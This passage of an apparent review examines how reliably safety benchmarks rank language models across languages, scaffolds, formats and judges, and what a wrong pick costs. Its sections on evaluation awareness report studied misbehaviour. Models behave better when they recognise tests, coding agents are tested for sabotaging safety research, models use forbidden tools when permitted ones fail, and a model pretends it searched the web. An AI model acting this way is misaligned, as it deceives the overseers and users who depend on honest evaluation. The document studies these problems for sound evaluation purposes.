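Here σ converts a number into a probability, and αᵢ measures how sharply request i separates safer from less safe configurations. The difficulty of request i in language L, hᵢL, is the same for every configuration, so it changes their scores but not their order. The order in language L depends on θⱼ + δⱼL, where θⱼ is configuration j's safety in English and δⱼL is its adjustment for that language.

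GPT and Claude models were usually less safe outside English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were usually less safe in English. Overall, 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English. Grok's replies were harmful 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% of the time in Bengali. Only about 2% of Grok's safe replies came from failing to understand the request, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the difference.

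These adjustments were smaller than the differences between models, with standard deviations of 0.38 for δ and 0.70 for θ. Zhang and colleagues also refitted the statistical model with each of the other languages replacing English as the reference, so that θ described safety in that language. The resulting rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.88. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 15% of pairs of models change order between two languages. The true share could be higher or lower, because several configurations of one model are nearly duplicates and the fit uses all the languages together. Language appears to change scores more than it changes the order, but it can reverse the order of two close models from different developers.

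In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. They emphasize how unstable the results were, with a prompt receiving the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. But this is a very strict measure of agreement. If prompts independently received their usual label 84% of the time in each language, all 12 labels would match in only about 12% of cases.

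In this study, too, safety results varied more between models than between languages for the same model. Averaged over languages, the share of replies that the judge labeled safe ranged from 4.6% for Qwen 1.5 to 83.7% for Grok-3. For each model, the share varied by 4 to 14 percentage points across languages. Differences of that size could reorder the five models whose averages lie between 56% and 61%, but not Qwen 1.5 and Grok-3.

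The choice of measure also affects these ranks. Llama 4 gave more safe replies than Claude Sonnet 4 (79% against 60%), but also more unsafe ones (5.3% against 2.6%). The judge labeled refusals and ambiguous replies separately, and Claude had more of both. On these figures, a buyer who wants helpful answers would prefer Llama, and one who wants the fewest harmful answers would prefer Claude.

### One property or several

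The data from Zhang and colleagues also provide the best evidence that part of safety is a single property. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that can reproduce the pattern of which models refuse which requests. The first factor was 7.37 times as large as the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required to treat the data as one-dimensional. Models that refused requests about theft, for example, generally also refused requests about weapons. On XSafety, another multilingual test, the ratio was only 3.31, so the evidence there is borderline.

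All of those requests ask a chatbot for something harmful, so the property is a tendency to refuse them. This tendency seems to extend to agents. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test that used forbidden requests from StrongREJECT and three jailbreaks. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. This result, the high agreement on fraud in the crossed study, and the 0.67 in *SSP-Bench* suggest that different refusal tests rank models in broadly similar orders. If so, disagreement about closely ranked models, such as those that swapped places when Zhang reworded the judge's instructions, is mostly a measurement problem.

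Refusal is only one part of safety, and a ranking by refusal partly reflects how reluctant a model is to answer requests in general. In *SSP-Bench*, Claude 3.5 responded safely to 99% of the harmful requests but answered only 68% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3 answered every harmless request but handled only 56% of the harmful ones safely. A model can do well on both, as GPT-5 did with scores of 97% and 93%.

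Other results are hard to explain with a single property. The five Qwen models that ranked third to sixth on the new harmful requests took the last five places on *SSP-Bench*'s privacy test. That test gives a model a legal or medical document containing invented personal details, along with a task such as summarizing it. The model passes if it doesn't repeat the details. Qwen3.5-27B beat GPT-4o by 31 points on harmful requests and trailed it by 31 on privacy. Some of Qwen's failures came from details that appeared in its visible reasoning but not in its final answer. However, a judge that also caught paraphrased details ranked the models in a similar order. These requests don't sound harmful, so a strong tendency to refuse offers little protection.

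Differences between average scores are weaker evidence that safety tests disagree. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, argues that safety is several properties rather than one. On tests by Aymara, an evaluation company, 20 models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. But an exam with easy and hard parts would also give very different averages, even if both parts measured the same ability. Tests disagree about which model is safer only if the models rank differently on them.

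The evidence therefore suggests that tests of clearly different behaviors disagree because safety is several properties, while tests that claim to measure the same behavior disagree because they measure it poorly. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are in the second group, as are the privacy tests in the crossed study. Such disagreements can start with how a test defines unsafe behavior. The privacy test in *SSP-Bench*, for example, counts a model as unsafe if it repeats a patient's details when a user asks for a paraphrase of that patient's record. Some hospitals would call that a leak, while others would say the model did what it was asked. A hospital needs to decide which view it takes before it compares models, then test them on its own kind of documents with a scorer that applies that decision.

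## From the tested model to the deployed system

A hospital can test models on its own documents and still choose the wrong one if it tests the models alone but deploys one inside a larger program. Premise 6 is that the tested system is the same as the deployed system, including its filters, tools and scaffold. Most safety tests send one request to a model on its own and score one answer. Inside a scaffold, the same model may see only part of the user's question, work from instructions generated by another model call, or revise its answer after criticism. A scaffold could, for example, split a dangerous request into parts that each look harmless.

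As with other kinds of shift, model A falls behind model B only if its performance drops more than B's, by a margin larger than A's original lead. The industrial maintenance competition described earlier varied the scaffold around a single model, so it can't show whether models react differently to the same scaffold. Testing that requires several models and several scaffolds.

### Six models in four systems

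Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six leading models from February 2026 on the same questions in four systems:

- **Direct:** the model gets the question and answers it in one call.
- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
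- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

The questions came from BBQ, TruthfulQA, a mix of the refusal tests XSTest and OR-Bench, and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then added the sycophancy test and the sixth model. The study has 60,112 scored answers.

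On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under multi-agent and 68.6% under map-reduce. ReAct and multi-agent each changed the average by less than 2 points, the margin Gringras had set in advance for a negligible effect, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The table shows the average share of safe answers for the five models with results on all four tests.

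| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% |

Opus came first in every system. Four of the ten model pairs changed order between direct calls and map-reduce, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.2, but most of those four were nearly tied under map-reduce. Only the DeepSeek and Llama pair passes the earlier test for a reversal, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between the models' results. DeepSeek led Llama by 3.2 points when called directly and trailed it by 12.8 under map-reduce.

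The average also combines opposite effects. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and raised the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4. That rise isn't clearly an improvement in safety, because three quarters of those prompts are harmless and a system that refuses less scores higher on them. GPT-5.2's rate of unnecessary refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's rate of refusing unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

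### Which models change places on sycophancy

The largest differences between models were on the sycophancy test. Each question describes a user with a strong opinion, and the model passes if it chooses the answer the user would not favor.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
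| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

Under map-reduce, Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Gringras emphasizes this contrast, but Opus still ranked above Llama 4. Its lead shrank from 38.0 points to 2.4.

Opus and GPT-5.2 are the better candidate for a reversal. Opus led by 6.5 points when called directly and trailed by 13.6 under map-reduce. With the same assumed correlation, the 95% intervals for Opus's lead are about 1 to 12 points and −19 to −8 points. Both exclude zero, so the pair passes the basic test. But this pair was picked from ten, and correcting for that would widen the first interval enough to include zero. So GPT-5.2 is clearly less sycophantic under map-reduce, while Opus's lead in direct calls is less certain. Under ReAct and multi-agent, all five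 models kept the order they had in direct calls.

Opus and Llama 4 may have moved in opposite directions because they split the questions differently. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions on half of the items, and Llama 4 did so on a quarter. Opus passed 18.7% of the items where it mentioned them and 46.0% of the others. Gringras found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, and the items with mentions may have been harder.

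### The missing answer options

Much of the damage from map-reduce came from a mismatch between the scaffold and the tests, because the calls that answer the sub-questions rarely received the answer options. Gringras traced 150 runs, some on questions without options. Option markers appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 0, 3 and 5 of the inputs to the first, second and third sub-question calls. The final call received the whole question again, along with the answers that earlier calls had produced without the options.

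To measure the effect of this loss, Gringras added the options to every sub-question on 200 items from TruthfulQA and BBQ.

| Model | Safe, direct | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, options restored | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

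Restoring the options also brought the ranking closer to the direct one. Kendall's tau with the direct ranking rose from 0.6 under ordinary map-reduce to 0.8. Only one pair was then out of order, and its two models were two answers apart. The added text also told the models to consider the options, so that instruction may have contributed to the recovery.

Scaffolds with the same name can have very different effects. In a small trial with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a map-reduce chain from LangChain, a popular toolkit, lowered it by only 4. The LangChain version included the original question in its sub-question calls.

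The instructions inside a scaffold also affect scores. Gringras compared chains that had the same number of calls but increasingly insistent warnings about bias. The strongest warnings lowered BBQ accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, mainly because models answered "cannot be determined" when the passage did contain the answer. The ranking was more stable than the scores, with only GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 changing places among the six models.

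These scaffolds are simpler than those in many products. They had no web search or outside documents, and Gringras did not test whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Opus 4.6 also helped to build the test software, and this might have biased the tests in its favor in ways that can't be detected by excluding its results.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended safety questions

Most products don't give the model a list of answers to choose from, so Gringras also asked 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. In open-ended form, the share of safe answers was higher by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, while the share of correct answers on MMLU was 9.2 points lower. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and scoring.

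The top two models on sycophancy switched places when the format changed. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice but trailed it by 60.0% to 75.0% in open-ended form. Gringras cites this as evidence that format can reorder models, but the comparison used only 70 questions, and the choice of those questions may explain the apparent reversal better. On the main study's 500 questions, Opus had led in multiple choice too. The multiple-choice ranking of all five models there matches the open-ended ranking, except for DeepSeek and Mistral, which were close together.

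All five models scored between 97.5% and 100% on the open-ended form of BBQ, compared with 90.0% to 96.7% in multiple choice. For a buyer whose product takes open questions, the models hardly differ on these items, regardless of how they rank in multiple choice.

Scoring scaffolded answers can also introduce new errors. In one trial, the program that looked for an answer letter counted the pronoun "I" as an option. One toolkit produced long replies containing phrases like "I can determine", while another usually produced a single letter. The toolkits' scores differed by 48 points until Gringras corrected the error, which reduced the gap to 15.

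### What a reliability of 0.251 means

Gringras uses a generalizability coefficient, G, to measure how well models' average scores reflect lasting differences between them. It has the same form as the reliability formula used earlier for agent tests, but with four scaffolds and with four safety tests in place of the tasks. In this analysis, 59% of the variance came from differences between models that changed from test to test. G is also the expected correlation between models' average scores on two new sets of similar scaffolds and tests. Gringras estimated it at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.251 would put about 42% of model pairs in opposite orders on the two sets. That share would be 50% at the low end of the interval and 16% at the high end.

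The interval is this wide because the calculation used only five models. Leaving out the sycophancy test raised the estimate to 0.58, and a method that could include Gemini 3 Pro gave 0.37. The study therefore gives no good reason to base a deployment decision on a single composite score, but it doesn't show that such a score is useless.

Papers citing earlier versions of the study describe the result as if safety rankings reversed completely from one test to another. Before Gringras excluded faulty records, G was 0.00, with an interval up to 0.75. But even a true value of zero would mean that the rankings were unrelated, not reversed.

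The study also highlights that the choice of test explained 33 times as much of the variation in results as the choice of scaffold (15.1% against 0.5%). Those effects are shared by all the models, so they don't change the rankings. Effects that differ between models, which can change the rankings, explained 1.9% of the variation for tests and 0.5% for scaffolds, compared with 1.5% for the models' overall differences.

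### When a model recognizes a test

A test can also differ from deployment in ways that let a model recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score overstates how safely it will behave in deployment. If some models do this more often than others, a safety ranking partly reflects differences in test recognition.

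Suppose model A gives harmful responses to 10% of requests in deployment and model B to 6%. Both respond safely whenever they detect a test. A detects 80% of the test items as such, so its harm rate on the test is 0.2 × 10% = 2%. B detects 17%, so its rate is 0.83 × 6%, or about 5%. The test therefore ranks A as safer, although B is safer in deployment. If both detected 80%, their rates would be 2% and 1.2%, and the test would rank them correctly.

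There is good evidence that models can recognize tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of 37 open-weight models did better than chance at a similar task. Much of this success came from recognizing the format, and several of the better models fell to about chance when a prompt's format no longer matched its real purpose.

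Whether recognition changes behavior is less clear. Nayan and colleagues added a sentence to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. Telling the models a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling them the situation was real lowered it further, to 12.2%, so the models may have reacted to any hint of consequences.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, also found only weak effects when they told seven open-weight models about the evaluation. Other features of the environment mattered more. In 18 of 21 comparisons, models used a forbidden tool more often when the permitted tool had failed permanently than when it was only delayed. A test in which the tools always work would miss that behavior.

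Studies of models' written reasoning disagree as well. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentions of a test had little effect on open-weight models' answers, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such mentions raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate. The kind of test mentioned may also matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B's rate of compliance with requests from a safety test was 24 to 46 points higher when its reasoning mentioned a test of ability than when it mentioned a test of safety.

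The order can change only if recognition also helps some models more than others. *HarvestBench* (2026) has agents play a game in which they can pay to avoid killing animals. Telling the agents that the game was an evaluation cut Claude Sonnet's kill rate from 19% to 10% but did not significantly change Claude Haiku's. Telling them that the score included animal deaths brought both rates below 1%, leaving almost no difference to rank.

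The closest evidence that compares two models comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as described in a FAR.AI talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When researchers suppressed internal features related to fake or suspicious content, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which moved its results toward those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Part of the newer model's lead may have depended on recognizing tests, but the talk does not report that the ranking reversed.

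In the data from Nayan and colleagues, the models that were best at recognizing tests changed their compliance least when the framing changed (Spearman correlation of −0.79). This counts against the idea that the models that recognize tests best gain the most from doing so. None of these studies reports whether a safety ranking of several models changes when the models stop recognizing the test. Qi and colleagues and Nayan and colleagues ran the same models with and without explicit notices, so their data could be used to check how those notices affect the ranking.

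### How the UK AI Security Institute measures realism

Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognize, but then they need a way to measure realism. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, did this for a test of whether coding agents sabotage safety research at an AI company. Another model played the user and wrote the results of the agent's tool calls. To find out what gave the test away, they compared three sets of records:

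1. Real work that the institute's staff had done with a coding agent.
2. The same kinds of tasks in the simulated environment.
3. The sabotage scenarios in the simulated environment.

A model that can tell the second set from the first has noticed something artificial about the environment. If it can recognize only the third set, the task itself looks suspicious. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of records and asked which was more likely to be a test. They also loaded single records and asked the model whether it had just been in a test, and they counted how often models said they might be in a test without being asked.

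On ordinary tasks, the best model identified the simulated record in 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models asked recognized the sabotage scenarios more easily. That may be hard to avoid, because a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it gets an unusually sensitive task. It would probably suspect a test if the same task came up in real use too, so the test could still predict its behavior.

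Across the scenarios, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but the researchers could not see its reasoning, so its rate isn't comparable with the others. They found no clear sabotage by any of the four models. The results therefore don't rank the models on sabotage, and a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught could still have passed.

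### Simulating a deployment before release

A test built from real conversations avoids many of the cues that give tests away. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, developed a way to run such a test before a model's release:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
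4. Use fixed judge instructions to estimate how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The study applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments and covered 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use. GPT-5.2 labeled the simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real traffic.

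Forecasting whether a kind of misbehavior will rise or fall means ranking the new model against the old one. When the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. Among the cases that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while those tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

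The correlation of 0.91 between the forecast and real rates overstates how well the simulation predicted exact rates. Some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast can correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

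The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Differences between the simulated and real software caused most of the largest errors. When Williams and colleagues removed that source of error from the calculation, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. In this case, premise 6 mattered more than the change in users' requests.

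Agents make the software harder to reproduce because their actions depend on files and outside services. In a separate experiment with coding agents, another model simulated the results of tool calls. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated record for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the simulator gained access to the original record, the code, past tool results and read-only services.

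Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the simulation picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance but wrong in more than a third of comparisons. All the models tested were from OpenAI.

Rare harms are harder to measure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Two models with very different rates of such a failure would usually both score zero. The method also can't cover uses that don't appear in the old conversations, such as ones a new tool makes possible. The main study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers who build their own products on the model, so its rates may not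 apply to companies that use the model in any of these ways.

A company with its own records can replay the same requests through its complete product with each candidate model. This tests the scaffold, filters and instructions together, as long as the replay reproduces the tools realistically. The earlier replies in those records come from the company's current model, so the other candidates must continue conversations that another model began. This caused only modest errors between GPT-5 versions, but it could matter more between models from different developers. Including some requests that open a conversation would give every candidate the same start.

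## What is lost by choosing the top-ranked model

A company that has ranked its candidates still has to pick one, and it needs to know how much harm a wrong pick would add. The selection cost measures this. If h(j) is the harm rate of candidate j in use and the company chooses model m, then

selection cost = h(m) − lowest h(j) among the candidates.

The loss is never negative, and it is zero if the company chose the best candidate. It depends only on the gap between the chosen model and the best one, so the order of the other models doesn't affect it.

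### Why rank correlation is a poor guide

Suppose a company chooses the top-ranked model in a test of six. The table lists the models by test rank and shows two sets of harm rates they might have in use.

| Place on the test | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Kendall's tau | Selection cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.0% | −1.00 | 0.5 points |
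| Case 2 | 15% | 5% | 16% | 17% | 18% | 19% | 0.87 | 10 points |

The company's choice adds only five harmful responses per thousand requests in the first case, where every pair of models has changed order, but a hundred per thousand in the second, where only one of the 15 pairs has.

Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) show in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* that the same problem arises with real models. They compared six methods for choosing among 43 image-recognition models when the user has no labeled images of the new task. Each method ranks the models using a text description of the task and the models' results on other tasks. Earlier researchers had graded such methods by how many of the true top five models each method found, and by Kendall's tau among the top five. Kwon and colleagues instead calculated, for each of 22 tasks, how much accuracy the user loses by choosing the top-ranked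 model instead of the best one, which they call simple regret.

They then compared the methods two at a time on each task. In 43.1% of these comparisons, the method with the higher tau chose the less accurate model, with an average loss of 2.46 percentage points. The count of top-five models was a better guide, but the method with the higher count still chose the less accurate model in 25.7% of comparisons, with an average loss of 3.32 points. A tau based on only five models is noisy, so the 43.1% figure probably exaggerates the problem for longer rankings.

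In the same data, relying on a general leaderboard by always choosing the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy gave results 7.23 points below the best model on an average task. Choosing the model with the best average over all the other tasks narrowed the gap to 5.83 points, and giving more weight to similar tasks narrowed it to 4.66. When Kwon and colleagues assigned the same weights to tasks at random, the gap grew to 9.08, so misjudging which tests are relevant can be worse than weighting them all equally. No single model could have closed the gap, since even the one with the highest average accuracy on the 22 tasks, identified in hindsight, was 5.52 points below the best model on an average task.

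A loss of 5 points matters more when the candidates span 6 points than when they span 50. Kwon and colleagues also divide each loss by the range from the best model to the weakest one that is not an outlier. Choosing the ImageNet leader lost about 25% of that range, and using the method that weighted similar tasks lost 18%.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* that the model whose performance drops least from test to use may be less accurate both before and after the shift, so choosing it is not a safe substitute.

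### The optimizer's curse

Because of the winner's curse, even a company that chooses the right model should expect more harm than the model's score suggests. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this effect in decision-making the *optimizer's curse* and show that it occurs even when every score is correct on average. Let Vⱼ be the estimated value of option j and μⱼ its true value, where higher is better.

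1. Let b be the option that is truly best. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is always at least V_b.
2. V_b equals μ_b on average, so the chosen option's estimate is on average at least μ_b.
3. The chosen option's true value cannot exceed μ_b. On average, its estimate is therefore at least as high as its true value, and it is strictly higher if noise can change which option wins.

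For harm rates, where lower is better, the winner's measured rate is too low. The table shows the size of this effect when three options differ in true value by equal steps and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The first three columns come from Smith and Winkler (2007), who published a correction to their paper after finding an error in its simulation. The last column is the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the size of one step, which is the smallest loss a wrong choice can cause. All values except the chances are in standard errors.

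| Step between options | Chance of choosing the best | Average overstatement of the winner | Average selection cost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The selection cost is zero when the options are equal, although the overstatement is largest then. Both are small when the options are far apart. The selection cost is highest in between, where the options differ enough to matter but noise can still hide the difference. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse biases the forecast but does not make the decision a bad one. A company can sensibly choose the winner as long as it plans for a higher harm rate than the winner's score indicates.

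Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the company already knows about similar options. If true harm rates among comparable models have mean M and standard deviation τ, and a score has standard error s, the adjusted rate is

M + (score − M) × τ² / (τ² + s²),

assuming that the true rates and the errors follow normal distributions. Suppose comparable models average 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. One candidate scores 1% on a short test with a standard error of 2 points, and another scores 2% on a long test with a standard error of 0.5. The adjusted rates are 3.0% and 2.2%, so the second candidate is the better choice. If both scores had the same standard error, the adjustment would make the forecasts more realistic but leave the order unchanged.

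The adjustment assumes that errors average out over repeated tests. A test with too few agent tasks produces the same error every time, so a company would have to increase s to allow for the shift. To do that, it needs to know roughly how much models' scores usually differ between test and use.

### Selection cost on HELM Safety

Bhatti and Vaddina measured the selection cost on real safety results. They took HELM Safety's HarmBench results for 44 models on 393 requests in seven categories of harm, and counted a reply as harmful if either of two judges did. Their procedure imitates a company that chooses a model using the data it has and then receives new requests:

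1. Draw two, three or five candidates at random, or use all 44.
2. Divide the requests into five parts.
3. Choose the candidate with the lowest harm rate on four of the parts.
4. On the fifth part, subtract the harm rate of whichever candidate did best there from the harm rate of the chosen one.
5. Repeat with each part left out in turn, and average the results.

When the requests were divided at random into five parts, choosing the top-ranked model lost an average of 0.3 percentage points with two candidates and 3.0 with all 44. When each category was kept together, so that the fifth part contained only categories absent from the other four, the average loss was 4.5 points with two candidates and 11.3 with all 44.

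With two candidates and a random division, the procedure chose the wrong model about 6% of the time, losing about 4 points per mistake. With new categories, it chose the wrong model 21% of the time, losing about 20 points per mistake.

The next table shows how the loss from choosing the top-ranked model grew with the number of candidates when the categories were new. It comes from a separate run, so its figure for two candidates differs slightly from the one above.

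| Candidates | Harm rate of the model chosen beforehand | Harm rate of the best model in hindsight | Selection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 18.7% | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 19.5% | 12.8% | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 16.2% | 6.5% | 9.7 points |
| 44 | 11.3% | 0.0% | 11.3 points |

The chosen model's harm rate fell by half as the number of candidates rose from two to 44, so a wider gap between that rate and the best rate in hindsight is not a reason to consider fewer models. The gap grew because the best rate fell even faster. A larger group is more likely to include a model that does very well on any given part.

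Comparing the chosen model with the best one in hindsight also sets a standard that no company could meet, because a different model can be best on each part. With 44 candidates, some model always had a harm rate of zero on the part left out, but the safest model overall had a rate of 3.3% on the full set. When Bhatti and Vaddina instead compared the chosen model with the candidate that did best over all 393 requests, the chosen model's harm rate was 0.1 to 1.8 points higher when the parts left out were random and 2.2 to 8.4 points higher when they were new categories.

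They prove that the expected cost has two components. One is the regret of the choice, which is how much worse the chosen model truly is than the best candidate on requests of the new kind. The other is the optimism of hindsight, because the apparent winner on the fifth part was partly lucky. With k candidates, m requests for choosing and n requests in the fifth part,

regret ≤ √(ln k / 2m) + 2Δ

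optimism ≤ √(ln k / 2n).

Here Δ is the largest change in any candidate's true harm rate between the two kinds of request. It counts twice because the new requests can make the chosen model worse by Δ and a rejected one better by Δ. More requests shrink both square roots but not Δ. With 44 candidates and about 79 requests per part, the limit on optimism is 15.5 points, too loose to show how much of the measured loss was due to luck. The random division involves the same kind of luck but produced a loss of only 3.0 points, which suggests that the new categories caused most of the 11.3-point loss.

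How much is lost depends heavily on the judge. With all 44 candidates and new categories, the loss was 1.2 points using only the GPT judge's verdicts and 9.2 points using only the Llama judge's. With two candidates, the losses were closer, at 3.0 and 4.3 points. The two judges ranked the 44 models similarly (tau = 0.86) but put different models first.

The loss also varied between parts, from 1.3 to 11.8 points with two candidates. Much of it came from copyright requests, which make up 100 of the 393 requests. Without them, the extra loss from new categories fell from 4.1 points to 1.1. Zhang's rewording of a judge's instructions also changed harm rates most in the copyright category, so part of this loss may come from the scoring rather than the models' behavior.

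HELM's HarmBench results are an extreme case among the datasets that Bhatti and Vaddina examined. With two candidates, new categories raised the loss from choosing the top-ranked model from 0.02 to 0.5 points on the 2024 version of AIR-Bench and from 0.4 to 0.8 on SORRY-Bench. They did not raise it on a set of 99 simple safety requests. Only three of seven datasets passed the researchers' preset test for a higher loss. The loss was small where several models gave no harmful responses, because the candidates could differ only slightly.

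In HarmBench's original results, which Bhatti and Vaddina grouped by jailbreak method, another model was safer than the overall safest model against 14 of the 16 methods, but the loss with two candidates was only 0.2 points. The researchers had predicted a larger loss for datasets whose rankings varied more between groups, but the correlation across six datasets was −0.03. Six datasets are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result gives no reason to use ranking instability as a measure of loss.

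These figures measure only harm. The model with the lowest harm rate on HELM's HarmBench requests refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate and ranked 37th of 44 on that measure. A company that also cares about needless refusals should decide how many of them are as bad as one harmful response, then use the combined total to calculate what it loses by choosing the top-ranked model.

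### Decision rules for models A and B

The earlier invented example shows how different rules can lead to different choices. Model A has a harm rate of 2% on ordinary requests and 20% on agent tasks, and model B has rates of 5% and 8%. Model A ranks first on the static test, in which 10% of requests are agent tasks. The company expects agent tasks to make up between 10% and 40% of requests in actual use.

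| Rule | Choice | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the leader of the static test | A | The published ranking |
| Lowest expected harm | A if the expected share of agent tasks is below 20%, B if it is above | Harm rates by type and a forecast of the mix |
| Lowest worst-case harm | B, with 6.2% against 9.2% | Harm rates by type and limits on the mix |
| Minimax regret | B, with 1.5 points against 3.0 | Harm rates by type and limits on the mix |
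| Shortlist, then test on the intended use | The model that does better in the test | Sample requests and reliable scoring |
| No more than 5% harm at any expected mix | Neither | Accurate harm rates in use and a reason for the limit |

*Expected harm* depends only on the average share of agent tasks, because each model's harm rate changes linearly with that share. If every share from 10% to 40% is equally likely, the average is 25%, and B is better, with an expected harm rate of 5.75% compared with 6.5% for A. If the company instead gives a 10% share an 80% chance and a 40% share a 20% chance, the average is 16%, and A is better, at 4.9% compared with 5.5% for B. Choosing the model with the lowest expected harm fails when the forecast is wrong. It can also favor a model that causes severe harm on a rare type of request, unless the company gives such harm more weight.

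*Worst-case choice* can be made without probabilities, but it depends only on each model's harm rate under its worst mix. Suppose a third model has a harm rate of 6% on every type of request. It would be chosen under this rule because its worst rate is 0.2 percentage points lower than B's. At 10% agent tasks, however, its harm rate would be 2.2 points higher than A's. The rule makes most sense when the worst mix could realistically occur and its consequences would be hard to reverse.

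*Minimax regret* picks the model with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the number of points lost by choosing that model instead of the best one. A's maximum regret is 3.0 points, when agent tasks make up 40% of requests, and B's is 1.5, when they make up 10%. The rule therefore picks B, even though A leads the static test. If the company could rule out shares above 25%, A's maximum regret would fall to 0.75 points and the rule would pick A.

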